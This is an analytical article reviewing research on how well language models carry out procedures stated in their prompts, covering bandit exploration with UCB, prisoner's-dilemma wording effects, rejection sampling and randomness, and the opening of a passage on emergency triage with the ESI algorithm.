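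Saving memory is a sensible reason to avoid recursion, but team names and color themes are irrelevant to the choice. Varying details like these still changed the share of answers using a given algorithm by an average of 26 percentage points in five commercial models. Some of this is probably noise. Each model answered each prompt five times, so one different answer changes a share by 20 points. Identical prompts produced more than one kind of algorithm in 16.5% of cases. The published shift is also the largest difference among several cues, and chance tends to inflate a maximum. However, about half of the combinations showed little or no shift, so the others must have averaged over 50 points, which is more than single stray answers can explain.

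This experiment shows how the choice of control prompt can change the apparent effect of naming an algorithm. It doesn't measure adherence, because the models wrote programs without running them and most prompts left the choice of method open. When the prompt described the model as a computer science professor, GPT-5 usually tried an advanced method for Fibonacci numbers and failed the tests in all five runs. When the prompt described a junior developer, every model passed. When the prompt named the advanced method, GPT-5 passed in all five runs. Naming the algorithm would therefore seem to raise GPT-5's pass rate by 100 percentage points compared with the professor prompt, but not at all compared with the junior developer prompt.

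In another 120 runs, the prompt named an algorithm, and the models used it 118 times, counting near-synonyms as matches. This suggests that they usually comply with an explicit request for a familiar method, but it is not evidence that they would follow an unfamiliar one step by step.

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, studied names in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year in prison, and if both defect, three years. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years. Ong then flipped the payoffs so that "defect" had the consequences of "cooperate" and vice versa. A model that cooperated in the standard game for the sake of its consequences should now say "defect". The table shows how often models defected in the first round after reasoning step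 by step, in 20 runs per version:

| Prompt | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, flipped | Mistral-Nemo, standard | Mistral-Nemo, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Doesn't name the game | 0% | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Neutral wording, actions X and Y | 5% | 100% | 11% | 75% |

With neutral wording, both models responded strongly to the payoffs, so the familiar wording had probably made them more likely to follow the usual advice to start by cooperating. The neutral prompt also replaced prison sentences with lost dollars, so the change in action names may not explain the whole difference. Both models are old, and neither is a reasoning model.

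The test also has no reference answer, because the prompt states payoffs but no rule for choosing. In the flipped game, a purely selfish player should pick "cooperate", since it leads to a shorter sentence whatever the other player does. A model that always outputs "cooperate" may not be using the payoffs, but its answer could still be right for such a player. If the prompt had also included the rule "choose the action with the shorter sentence whatever the other player does", Ong could have marked each answer right or wrong.

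*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models on realistic stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a similar game, with and without numerical payoffs. With payoffs, the models chose the Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by switching alone, 7.7 points more often, and the outcome with the best total for both players 10.6 points less often. Explicit payoffs add information and also make the story look like a textbook game, so these shifts can't be attributed to wording alone.

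## Repeated bets with an exploration formula in the prompt

Ong's prompts gave the model every payoff. In a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, the player has to discover the payoffs by playing. Each of several arms pays a random amount around its own fixed average. In each round the player picks one arm and sees only what that arm pays. A player who always picks the arm with the best record may miss a better one, but trying other arms costs money when they turn out to be worse.

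Regret measures this loss as the expected winnings from always playing the best arm minus the expected winnings from the arms the player chose. Suppose a win is worth 1, and the best arm wins in 60% of rounds while every other arm wins in 40%. Each round on one of the other arms adds 0.2 to the regret, so 100 such rounds add 20.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is a standard way to keep regret low. If the player has tried an arm *n* times in *t* rounds and its average payout is *m*, its value is

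*m* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*).

UCB picks the arm with the highest value. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the arm. An untried arm has *n* = 0 and counts as infinitely valuable, so UCB tries every arm once before it compares any averages. Here is one choice at round 20:

| Arm | Tries | Average payout | Bonus | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.23 |
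| B | 4 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.72 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

UCB picks C, even though C's only try failed, because one try is little evidence of its value. A greedy player always takes the option with the highest average, so it picks A. UCB is deterministic, so a reference executor can calculate the one right choice for any history unless two values tie. Rules that choose at random need a different kind of test.

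### How much the prompt does for the model

Researchers can name or describe UCB in the prompt and leave the model to recall the formula, count the tries, average the payouts, calculate the bonuses and compare the results. They can also ask the model to write out each arm's value before choosing, so that a reader can see whether a wrong choice came from a wrong value. Or they can have a program calculate the averages and bonuses and put them in the prompt, so the model only has to add the two for each arm and compare the totals.

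Testing one model on the same histories with each amount of help would show which part of the work it gets wrong. The two main UCB experiments used different amounts of help and different models. Their published prompts also omit the formula, so neither experiment is a complete test of a supplied procedure.

### Handing over the values

Without such help, models tend to explore badly. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested them on small bandit problems and got good results only with substantial intervention. For example, they proposed replacing the raw list of choices and rewards with a summary of each arm's average reward and how often the model had tried it.

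In *EVOLVE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) also added UCB's own numbers to the summary. They tested two small Gemma models and two larger Gemini 1.5 models, all from Google, on 16 bandit tasks with 5 or 20 arms. The model played a shop or streaming service, and the arms were clothes or videos to recommend. In the version with the most help, each arm had an "exploitation value" (its average payout) and an "exploration bonus".

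In theory, the model only had to add the two numbers for each option and pick the option with the largest total. The published prompts contain a statement that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation, followed by a request for a choice, but no instruction to add the numbers or show any working.

Nie and colleagues ran each combination of model and method 30 times per task and compared its total winnings with those of every other combination. Each combination's score was its win rate, the share of these comparisons in which it had a statistically significant lead. UCB itself scored 90.6%.

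| Information in the prompt | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Summary | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Summary and UCB values | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% |

The summary helped the Gemini models, but adding UCB's values helped none of the four models. The average was already in the summary, so the bonus was the only new information. A model that always added the two numbers and chose the option with the largest total would have played much like UCB, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was far from doing so. But nobody had told it to add them, so its score isn't evidence that it can't follow the rule.

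The values made a much bigger difference in a harder task, recommending films to a new user each round. The reward there depends on both the film and the user, so estimating it takes a regression, which a model can hardly do without running code. Adding the values raised the win rate of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0% to 46.4% and that of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 7.1% to 64.3%. The matching version of UCB reached 96.4%. Nie and colleagues did not test a summary in this task, so some of the gain may come from the model having less raw data to interpret.

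Even adding the numbers correctly would not always reproduce UCB. In one printed example, a fashion shop has five items. The model has tried four of them once each, and only a frock has earned a reward. The fifth, a blouse, is untried but has the same bonus as the others, 1.00. The totals are therefore 2.00 for the frock and 1.00 for the blouse, so a model that added the numbers would choose the frock, while UCB would try the blouse first. In another printed example, nine of ten films have identical values to three decimals, which leaves them tied. If the prompts in the experiment looked like these, a model could follow the numbers exactly and still deviate from UCB.

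Models with similar scores can also fail for different reasons. Nie and colleagues measured how often each model chose its least-tried arm. They appear to have scaled the result so that 100% means trying all arms equally often. After 100 rounds, UCB was at 82.3%, Gemini 1.5 Pro with UCB values at 73.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash at 11.3%. Flash hardly explored, while Pro explored almost as evenly as UCB but made poor use of what it found. After 1,000 rounds, Pro had picked the best arm 23.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% for UCB and 16.8% for Flash.

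Fine-tuning worked better than any of the three prompts on the 16 tasks. After Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on UCB's choices, its win rate with only the raw history in the prompt rose to 65.6%. Like Podstawski's results with fine-tuned models, this shows what a model can learn from examples, not how well it follows a prompt. All of these models are from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

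### The knowing-doing gap

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked a model to calculate the values itself. Their prompt told Gemma2 27B to act according to UCB, in three steps:

1. Write down the algorithm.
2. Compute the value of every button, approximating if necessary.
3. Choose a button according to those values.

The model played 64 bandits for 50 rounds each, which makes 3,200 decisions. It could write up to 2,048 tokens per decision.

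Schmied and colleagues scored each decision twice. For "knowing", they compared the UCB values in the model's working with the true ones, and counted the working as correct if the same button had the highest value in both, even if the numbers were wrong. For "doing", they called the choice optimal if it had the highest true UCB value, greedy if it had the highest value among the buttons tried so far, and "other" if it was neither. A choice that fit both the optimal and greedy definitions counted as optimal.

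The model's working was correct in 87% of decisions. In those decisions, it made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the optimal one only 21% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap, a term from earlier work, because the model works out the right action but often doesn't take it. Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for correct working and 64% for greedy choices, which leads to the same conclusion.

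Their unusual definition of "greedy" changes what the result means. Once the model has tried every button, choosing the best one it has tried counts as optimal, because that button is also the best overall. A choice can therefore count as greedy only while some button is still untried. At round 20 in the table above, picking A for its high average would be greedy in the ordinary sense, but this scoring would classify it as "other".

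So the 58% shows mainly that Gemma kept returning to familiar buttons instead of trying new ones. It also means the model made at least half of its 3,200 decisions with a button still untried. UCB would have tried all ten buttons by round 10. A model that avoids the last few buttons faces the same decision in every later round, and each repetition counts as another failure. The result may reflect one persistent habit rather than many separate failures to apply the formula.

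Other results from Schmied and colleagues fit this reading. In one experiment, a program made the models try every arm once before choosing freely, and Gemma2 27B then came close to UCB's results. In another, without the UCB instructions, it tried about 65% of ten arms when they were labeled as colored buttons but almost 90% when they were labeled with numbers. The labels have no bearing on the algorithm, but they affected exploration, perhaps because a missing number is easier to notice in a list than a missing color.

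### Does a correct ranking count as knowing?

It is reasonable to ignore small errors in the values because UCB simply selects the arm with the highest one. A player who calculates 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 for the three arms in the table makes the same choice as one who calculates 1.23, 1.72 and 2.45. Schmied and colleagues found that the model struggled with exact logarithms and square roots but usually got the values approximately right. Their prompt allowed approximation, and requiring exact numbers would have made it a test of arithmetic.

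A model can often find the winner without the formula. While any button is untried, it only has to remember that untried buttons have infinite value, and at least half of the decisions were of this kind. Even with every button tried, picking the least-tried one gives the right answer in the table above. A model can therefore score high on "knowing" with a poor knowledge of how UCB weighs averages against bonuses.

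A diagnostic input would make these rules pick different arms. Suppose that at round 20 the player has tried the arms 12, 5 and 3 times, with averages of 0.75, 0.6 and 0. Their UCB values are 1.46, 1.69 and 1.41. UCB picks the second arm, a greedy player picks the first, and a player who favors the least-tried arm picks the third. Errors in the UCB values start to matter here because the second arm leads by less than 0.25.

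The errors in the one response that Schmied and colleagues print are larger than that. The model has tried blue 4 times and green 7 times, and it calculates values of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. Its own averages and formula actually give about 1.58 and 1.75. Both of the model's values are too low, so green still ranks above blue, but errors this large could easily change the winner in a closer case.

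The same response raises a more basic doubt about the gap. Gemma correctly gives the untried buttons infinite value, then writes that green has the highest value and picks green. The scoring would count this as correct knowledge followed by a wrong action, but the choice matches what the model had just written. The mistake is in the comparison, which ranks green's 1.47 above infinity. Comparing the values is part of UCB, so this looks like an error made partway through the algorithm. If most of the greedy choices arose this way, they came from mistakes in working out which button to pick, rather than from failures to pick the button the model had identified. A single response can't show how common this was, and what a model writes may not reflect how it chose.

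The prompt also doesn't specify which of the several versions of UCB to use. Nie and colleagues multiply the bonus by an adjustable constant. In worked solutions that Schmied and colleagues wrote for a training experiment, the bonus is √(1/*n*), without *t*. With that bonus, A in the table above has a value of 0.86, and B and C tie at 1.00 instead of C clearly winning. If a model and its examiner use different versions, they can choose different arms without either making a mistake. Printing the formula in the prompt would prevent this.

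### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues also trained two smaller models, Gemma2 2B and 9B, with reinforcement learning. The reward was the bandit's payout, minus a penalty when the response contained no valid choice. Both models' regret fell. On ten arms, the share of arms that the 2B model tried fell at first, then rose to about 12 percentage points above its original 40%. Adding a reward during training for trying a new arm raised the share from 50% to 70%.

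They conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is indirect, because they report a UCB test score only for the untrained 27B model. The reward also doesn't depend on the method, so a model that found a better way to play than UCB would earn more while following UCB less. Fine-tuning the 2B model on UCB's choices brought its regret close to UCB's, with or without written calculations in the training examples, so low regret doesn't require working through the formula in writing.

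### Meaning to explore

A model may fail to explore because it can't identify the options whose outcomes are most uncertain. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, argue that this is the main problem when models choose scientific experiments. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets from biochemistry and materials science. In one dataset, the model searches for the best of 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. It proposes five experiments at a time and receives the results after each batch, up to a limit of 50 experiments.

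The reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their chains of thought. Akke and colleagues had another language model rate how strongly each chain of thought expressed an intention to explore. They compared this rating with three measures of how exploratory the chosen experiments were, such as how many ingredients differed from those in earlier experiments. The correlation was about zero for two measures and weakly positive for the third. The models stayed closer to experiments they had already seen than almost any statistical method did.

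Akke and colleagues call this problem an intention-ability gap, because the models try to explore but choose experiments that add little information. It differs from a knowing-doing gap in that, they report, the models consistently act on their intention to explore. They also report that telling the models to explore changed none of the measures, but giving them a tool that estimates uncertainty made all three correlations positive. If the models just preferred not to explore, the instruction should have helped more than the tool.

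The argument is plausible, but part of it assumes that the chain of thought accurately reports the model's reasoning. Akke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the ingredients a model described as promising and those it selected. This shows that the model tended to select ingredients it described as promising, but not that it picked a given experiment in order to explore.

They trace the difficulty to the history in the prompt, which seems to draw models towards options already listed there. To test this, they removed the history from the version with the tool, so the model could use past results only through the tool. The model then explored much more, about as much as a standard statistical method that explores by random sampling. Some of that change may come from the tool, which suggests candidates and can favor uncertain ones. Removing the history made no reliable difference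 to the quality of the results.

An inability to find uncertain options does not explain Gemma's bandit results well. The prompt included the untried buttons, and the model gave them infinite value in the printed response. A more promising explanation is that the list of past rounds biases the model toward the buttons that appear in it, which never include untried ones. Researchers could test this by replacing the list with a summary of every button, including those with zero tries, and keeping the UCB instructions the same.

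A model told to "explore when uncertain" may try to follow the instruction and do it badly, because it has to estimate the uncertainty itself. UCB replaces that judgement with a calculation that uses a count and a square root. If the prompt gives a model the numbers and the rule for combining them, and the model still avoids untried arms, poor judgement of uncertainty is no longer a good explanation.

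### A reference that knows no more than the player

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) object to the common practice of scoring a model's decisions against a reference policy that has information the model lacks. A single score can't distinguish between failures caused by missing information and failures to use the available information well. They argue that the reference must therefore have no information that the model lacks.

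Their test has a model order stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden problems can arise, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, and the model receives only noisy signs of them. Each week it writes an assessment of what is happening and places an order. The reference policy receives the same signs, calculates how likely each problem is, and tries out possible orders on about 200 simulated futures.

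The skill score is 0 for a simple reordering rule that ignores the signs and 1 for the reference policy. In one episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, the model saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, which gives the model a score of 0.26.

Each of the four models noticed 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Their average scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The negative scores mean that the last two spent more than the simple rule. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models struggled to act on what they had noticed.

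As they disclose, their reference still has the advantage of using the exact probabilities behind the simulation, such as how likely congestion is to last another week, while the models have only a description in words. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from missing information. A model can also notice a problem and still order the wrong amount. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port, then ordered nothing because 104 units were already on the way, even though they were stuck behind that port. As with Gemma's comparison of 1.47 and infinity, the error was in the reasoning between the diagnosis and the decision.

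The prompt contained the rules of the simulation but no strategy, so the test doesn't measure adherence to one. But Deb and Krishnan's objection to privileged references also applies to bandits. Regret relies on such a reference, because it compares the player with someone who knows the best arm from the start. UCB uses only the choices and payouts that the player has seen, so comparing a model with UCB on the same history is fair in their sense.

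### Why regret can't measure adherence

A player can have low regret without following UCB. Suppose a model picks one of five arms at random and plays it in every round. One time in five it picks the best arm, and its regret is zero. UCB can't match that, since it has to try the four worse arms at least once. But the model agrees with UCB only in the first round, because four arms stay untried after that and UCB would pick one of them.

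Schmied and colleagues found something similar. With 20 arms and 50 rounds, Gemma2 9B and 27B had lower regret than UCB, although they had tried only about 45% of the arms. The arms' average payouts lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the best of 20 is typically around 0.95 and a random arm around 0.5. UCB incurs about 9 points of regret by trying all 20 once, and then has only 30 rounds left to benefit from what it learned. Schmied and colleagues call the models' lead an artifact of the short run. UCB's guarantees concern how regret grows over many rounds, so a rule that explores less can easily have lower regret over 50.

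High regret is equally weak evidence that a model isn't following the formula. In the choice at round 20, a model that follows UCB has to pick C, which adds to its regret if C really is a bad arm. Chance can also raise regret. In the noisiest bandits that Schmied and colleagues used, a single payout typically differs from the arm's average by about 3, while the arms' averages differ from each other by at most 1. Fifty rounds are far too few to identify the best arm reliably, so even a model that applies the formula perfectly will often choose badly. Deb and Krishnan found the same kind of luck in their simulation, where models beat the reference policy in 33 of 196 scored runs.

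To measure adherence, researchers would compare each choice with UCB's choice for the same history. This can mislead if the history comes from the model's own choices, because a model that avoids untried arms will keep facing the same decision and the same error will be counted repeatedly. A fixed set of histories avoids the problem. It could include histories with and without untried arms, and enough cases to distinguish UCB from the greedy rule and from always picking the least-tried arm. The prompt would have to include the formula and a rule for ties. A second version that also gave the calculated values would show how many errors came from arithmetic.

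## Coin flips by a sampling procedure: when the right answer is a distribution

Testers can mark each choice right or wrong under UCB, but not when a prompt tells the model to answer 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Either answer is allowed on any single draw, yet a model that answers 1 every time is not following the instruction. Testers therefore have to sample many answers and compare how often the model gives each one with the stated probabilities.

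### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is a standard way to get the right odds from a coin that has different ones. The coin proposes a result, and the procedure either keeps it or throws it away and flips again. The chance of keeping a result *x* is

*A*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / (*M* × *Q*(*x*)),

where *P* is the target probability and *Q* the coin's. *M* is the largest value of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), which keeps *A* from exceeding 1.

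With a fair coin and a target of 0.75, the ratio is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5 for a 1 and 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for a 0, so *M* is 1.5. The procedure therefore keeps every 1 and a third of the 0s. Here is what different treatments of the 0s do to 600 flips, half of which come up 1:

| 0s kept | Number of 1s | Number of 0s | Share of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Half | 300 | 150 | 67% |
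| None | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 300 | 300 | 50% |

Keeping half the 0s is an easy mistake to make, because the formula gives 0.5 if *M* is left out, and it is hard to detect. The standard error of a share measured on 100 independent draws is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points, so a perfect sampler will often produce a share anywhere between about 66% and 84%. With 100 draws, an ordinary significance test would miss the faulty 67% about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes around 220 draws, and detecting a two-point bias equally often takes about 3,700.

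### Asking for a decision instead of a flip

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of prompt. In direct sampling, the prompt states the odds and asks for a 0 or a 1. In verbalized rejection sampling (VRS), the prompt tells the model that it is a rejection sampler, describes the target distribution and a fair coin, and gives the result of one flip of that coin. The model then answers T to accept the flip or F to reject it. The standard VRS prompt names the method but doesn't include the formula.

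They tested Llama-3.1 70B, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 72B on 101 target probabilities, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each target they collected 100 answers, or 100 accepted flips under VRS. Every request started a fresh conversation. They also stated the probabilities in four ways: for a 1 only, for a 0 only, or for both in either order.

For two outcomes, the total variation distance between target and result is the difference between the two shares of 1s. Xiao and colleagues add up this distance over all 101 targets, so a score of 20 means the model was off by about 20 percentage points on average. The table gives averages over the four wordings. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

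| | Direct sampling | VRS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 21.0 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 20.3 | 5.5 |
| A model that leaves nothing to chance | 25 | 14 |
| A perfect sampler | 3 | 3 |

A perfect sampler scores about 3 rather than 0 because 100 draws rarely match the target exactly. Under direct sampling, the four real models did only slightly better than a hypothetical model that always gives the likelier answer. Under VRS, all four improved greatly, and three came within about four points of the perfect sampler's score.

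The prompt's wording also affected the scores. Llama's direct score was 25.4 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 12.5 with the better of the two wordings that gave both probabilities. The best wording differed between models. Asking for longer written reasoning helped Llama slightly but didn't consistently help GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen.

### The coin outside the model

In VRS, an ordinary program flips the fair coin. If the target is 0.5, *M* is 1 and the right decision is to accept every flip. A model that always answers T then produces perfectly fair flips, and all the randomness comes from the program.

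The 14 in the table is the score of a hypothetical model that accepts a flip whenever the acceptance probability is at least 0.5 and rejects it otherwise. Its decisions are never random, yet it beats every real model's direct score because the coin supplies randomness. GPT-4.1-nano's VRS score of 11.0 isn't much better, so it is weak evidence that the model can accept or reject flips with a given probability. The scores near 6 are stronger evidence, because a fixed rule of this kind can't produce them.

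Xiao and colleagues argue that the outside coin doesn't weaken their result, since classical rejection sampling also starts from a simple source of randomness and the model still has to decide whether to accept or reject. That is a fair defense of VRS as a method, but using it to test the model requires a comparison in which direct sampling also gets an outside coin flip, which they don't report.

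### How much comes from the algorithm?

VRS still requires the model to accept a third of the 0s at random, the same kind of choice that models get wrong when asked directly. The theoretical explanation for why VRS helps anyway is that the algorithm reduces the effect of the error. Suppose a model's probabilities are off by 10 points. Asked directly for 1s with probability 0.75, it produces them with probability 0.65 or 0.85. Under VRS, if it correctly accepts every 1, the error affects only the 0s, which are half the proposed flips. If it accepts 43% of the 0s instead of 33%, 1s make up 70% of the accepted flips, and if it accepts 23%, they make up 81%, so the final error is five or six points.

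More generally, let *c* be the largest error in the model's probabilities and *x* the result that the procedure sometimes rejects. Xiao and colleagues prove that VRS has the smaller worst-case error bound if

*c* < 1 / (*Q*(*x*) × *M*) − 1.

This allows errors of up to 33 points for a target of 0.75 but only 5 points for 0.95, so the guarantee nearly disappears when one outcome is almost certain. The proof also assumes that the model's errors are equally large whether it picks a number or decides on a flip, an assumption that has to be tested.

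To separate the effect of the wording from that of the algorithm, Xiao and colleagues ran an ablation without the random coin. The proposed flip is always 1, and the target varies so that the correct acceptance probability runs from 0 to 1. Llama scored 11.9 on this version, compared with 19.8 for direct sampling and 6.1 for full VRS (lower is better). Xiao and colleagues call the improvement from wording modest and attribute most of the gain to the algorithm. For Llama, however, the wording accounts for 8 of the 14 points gained, though this split is rough because the two versions test different mixes of probabilities. The GPT-4.1-nano results support their interpretation better. Without the coin, the new wording made that model worse (26.7 against 21.0), so its gain under full VRS must come from the algorithm and the coin.

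Llama's written reasoning in this version often left out *M*. Xiao and colleagues added an instruction on how to calculate it, which brings the prompt closer to a supplied procedure, and confirmed that Llama then calculated it correctly. Its score got worse, from 11.9 to 18.4 without the coin and from 6.1 to 7.4 with it. Having the correct odds evidently didn't help Llama act on them. Perhaps a clear "one third" leads the model to reject every time, while a muddled calculation leads to varied answers.

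### A correct description and an incorrect step

This happens in one printed response, where the target is 0.75 and the proposed flip is 0. Llama correctly calculates *M* = 1.5 and an acceptance probability of 0.3333. It then writes that it should draw a random number between 0 and 1 and accept the flip if the number is below 0.3333. Since it has no random number generator, it instead accepts only if the acceptance probability is at least 0.5, so it rejects the flip. It adds that this is "an incorrect application of rejection sampling".

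The answer F is acceptable, because a correct sampler rejects a 0 two times out of three, but the rule Llama used to reach it is wrong. If Llama used that rule every time, it would reject every 0 and produce only 1s. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in the bandit experiments, but here the prompt is partly at fault. It states in capital letters that the model does not have access to a random number generator, yet the decision requires one.

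A direct-sampling response for the same target contains a different error. Llama's response uses three imaginary coin flips and gives 0 only if all three are heads. Even with real coins, this procedure would have the wrong odds, because it gives a 1 with probability 7/8, or 0.875. Two flips would have given 0.75. The response then lists made-up flips ("tails, heads, tails") and answers 1.

### Checking the random number and the rule separately

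A procedure that makes the model write down its random number is easier to check. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, put one in the prompt for GPT-4o:

1. State the cumulative probabilities of the options.
2. Draw a number *u* between 0 and 1.
3. Give the option whose range contains *u*.

If A has probability 0.7 and B has 0.3, the answer is A for any *u* below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o followed this rule (step 3) in all 200 responses, and it answered A every time because the supposedly random *u* it wrote was never above 0.65. With five equally likely options, *u* varied more, but only 37.5% of the answers matched the *u* the model had written. Over five tasks, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.48 with the procedure and 0.52 without it, where 0 is a perfect match.

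The same model came within 0.03 on average when asked to state the distribution instead of sampling from it. Jang, Kim and Lee describe this as a split between what the model knows and what it does. But the prompts in these tasks already gave the probabilities, so the model may have done little more than copy them.

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) gets better random choices from a model by having it write a random string first and then derive its answer from the string. Models often did this by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after a division. On a coin with a 70% chance of tails, GPT-4o answered tails every time without this instruction. The instruction reduced its divergence from the target distribution by 92%. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as a real random number generator on the same coin. The prompt supplies no random numbers, but the program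 that runs the model still picks each character of the string at random from the probabilities the model assigns.

Misaki and Akiba also tried giving DeepSeek-R1 a new random string in each prompt. This improved its results too, which suggests that a shortage of usable randomness was a large part of the problem. Their prompt doesn't specify how to turn the string into an answer. A stricter test would supply both *u* and the rule for converting it, so that each prompt had one right answer and a reference executor could mark the response. A few well-chosen values of *u* on either side of 0.7 would then show more about whether the model follows the rule than hundreds of free draws.

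### Draws in one conversation

The standard error of 4.3 points holds only if the draws are independent, so each one needs a new conversation. *japancolorado's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, describes an informal test in which models asked for a coin flip said heads, then said tails when told "again". Two such flips always give exactly 50% heads, even though the second is completely predictable.

Longer lists have the same problem. When Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o for 20 draws in one response, the share of each outcome almost exactly matched its target probability. But the outcomes came in nearly the same order across ten separate lists, and the fair-coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. In 20 real flips, the number of heads typically differs from ten by about two. A test that checks only the overall share would pass these lists, even though the model wrote a balanced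 sequence instead of making 20 independent draws. Comparing the order of outcomes across lists can reveal this.

### Temperature

Temperature changes the distribution directly. At temperature *T*, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model answers immediately and gives "1" a probability of 0.75 at temperature 1, it will answer 1 in 86% of draws at temperature 0.6, in 63% at temperature 2, and always at temperature 0. A tester who used 0.6 would find a bias of 11 percentage points caused by the temperature setting. If the model reasons in writing first, temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and its effect on the answer is harder to predict.

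Misaki and Akiba ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of 0.6 and GPT-4o at 1.0, as the models' developers recommend. OpenAI's o4-mini doesn't let users set the temperature. Differences between these models may therefore partly reflect their temperature settings. Xiao and colleagues used each provider's default temperature.

Raising the temperature can't correct the odds when a model is nearly certain of its answer. For the 70/30 choice, GPT-4o favored A by about 2.5 million to one. Jang, Kim and Lee calculate that producing 70/30 odds would take a temperature near 17, but the maximum is 2.

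### Newer models and training

Models from late 2025 and 2026 are not reliably better. When Jang, Kim and Lee asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers and chose 73 most often, 11% of the time. On a fair coin, Gemini 3 Flash was off by 5.5 points and GPT-5.4 by 19.5, while Claude always gave the same side. The researchers asked for answers directly, so these results don't show how well the newer models would carry out a sampling procedure.

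Training models to follow instructions seems to be part of the cause. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares models before and after this training, and the random numbers became less uniform in all 15 usable pairs. Jang, Kim and Lee added the changes from instruction training to a Qwen model in stages, with the same prompt throughout, and its average distance from the target rose from 0.20 to 0.46. Training that rewards one best answer would plausibly have this effect.

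Other training can reverse it. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) treats sampling as a skill to fine-tune, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to sample from the distributions they state. The second paper also reports that models fine-tuned in earlier work improved on kinds of distribution they had not seen in training. As with fine-tuning on UCB's choices, these gains aren't evidence that a model is following its prompt.

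## Emergency triage with the hospital algorithm in the prompt

A program can run every procedure discussed so far if it is given the inputs. Hospital staff also follow a written algorithm when they triage patients, or decide how urgently each one needs care, but some of its steps require clinical judgement. One such algorithm, the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), sorts patients into five levels, from 1 for the most urgent to 5 for the least. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it.

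Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, put the algorithm in a prompt under a heading that ends with the words "FOLLOW EXACTLY". Their version has four steps:

- **Step A.** If the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, assign level 1.
- **Step B.** If the situation is high-risk, the patient is confused or lethargic, or the pain or distress is severe, assign level 2.
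- **Step C.** Estimate how many types of resources the patient will need, such as laboratory tests, a scan or intravenous fluids. Assign level 5 for none and level 4 for one. For two or more, go to step D.
- **Step D.** Assign level 3, but upgrade to level 2 if any vital sign is in the danger zone for the patient's age. For adults, that means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

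Suppose a 45-year-old woman has had pain and swelling in her left leg for two days, since a 12-hour car trip. She is alert and in moderate pain. She needs no lifesaving intervention, and the nurse sees nothing high-risk. She will need blood tests and a study of the veins in her leg, which count as two resources. The handbook uses nearly the same patient, with normal vital signs, as an example of level 3. If her heart rate is 110, step D in the prompt moves her to level 2.

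### How the study measured agreement

Srirag and colleagues compared the models' levels with the recorded ones using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors much more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two levels) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

An answer one level off adds 1 to the total of squared differences, and an answer four levels off adds 16. The total expected by chance assumes that the model gave each level as often as it did, but to random patients. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

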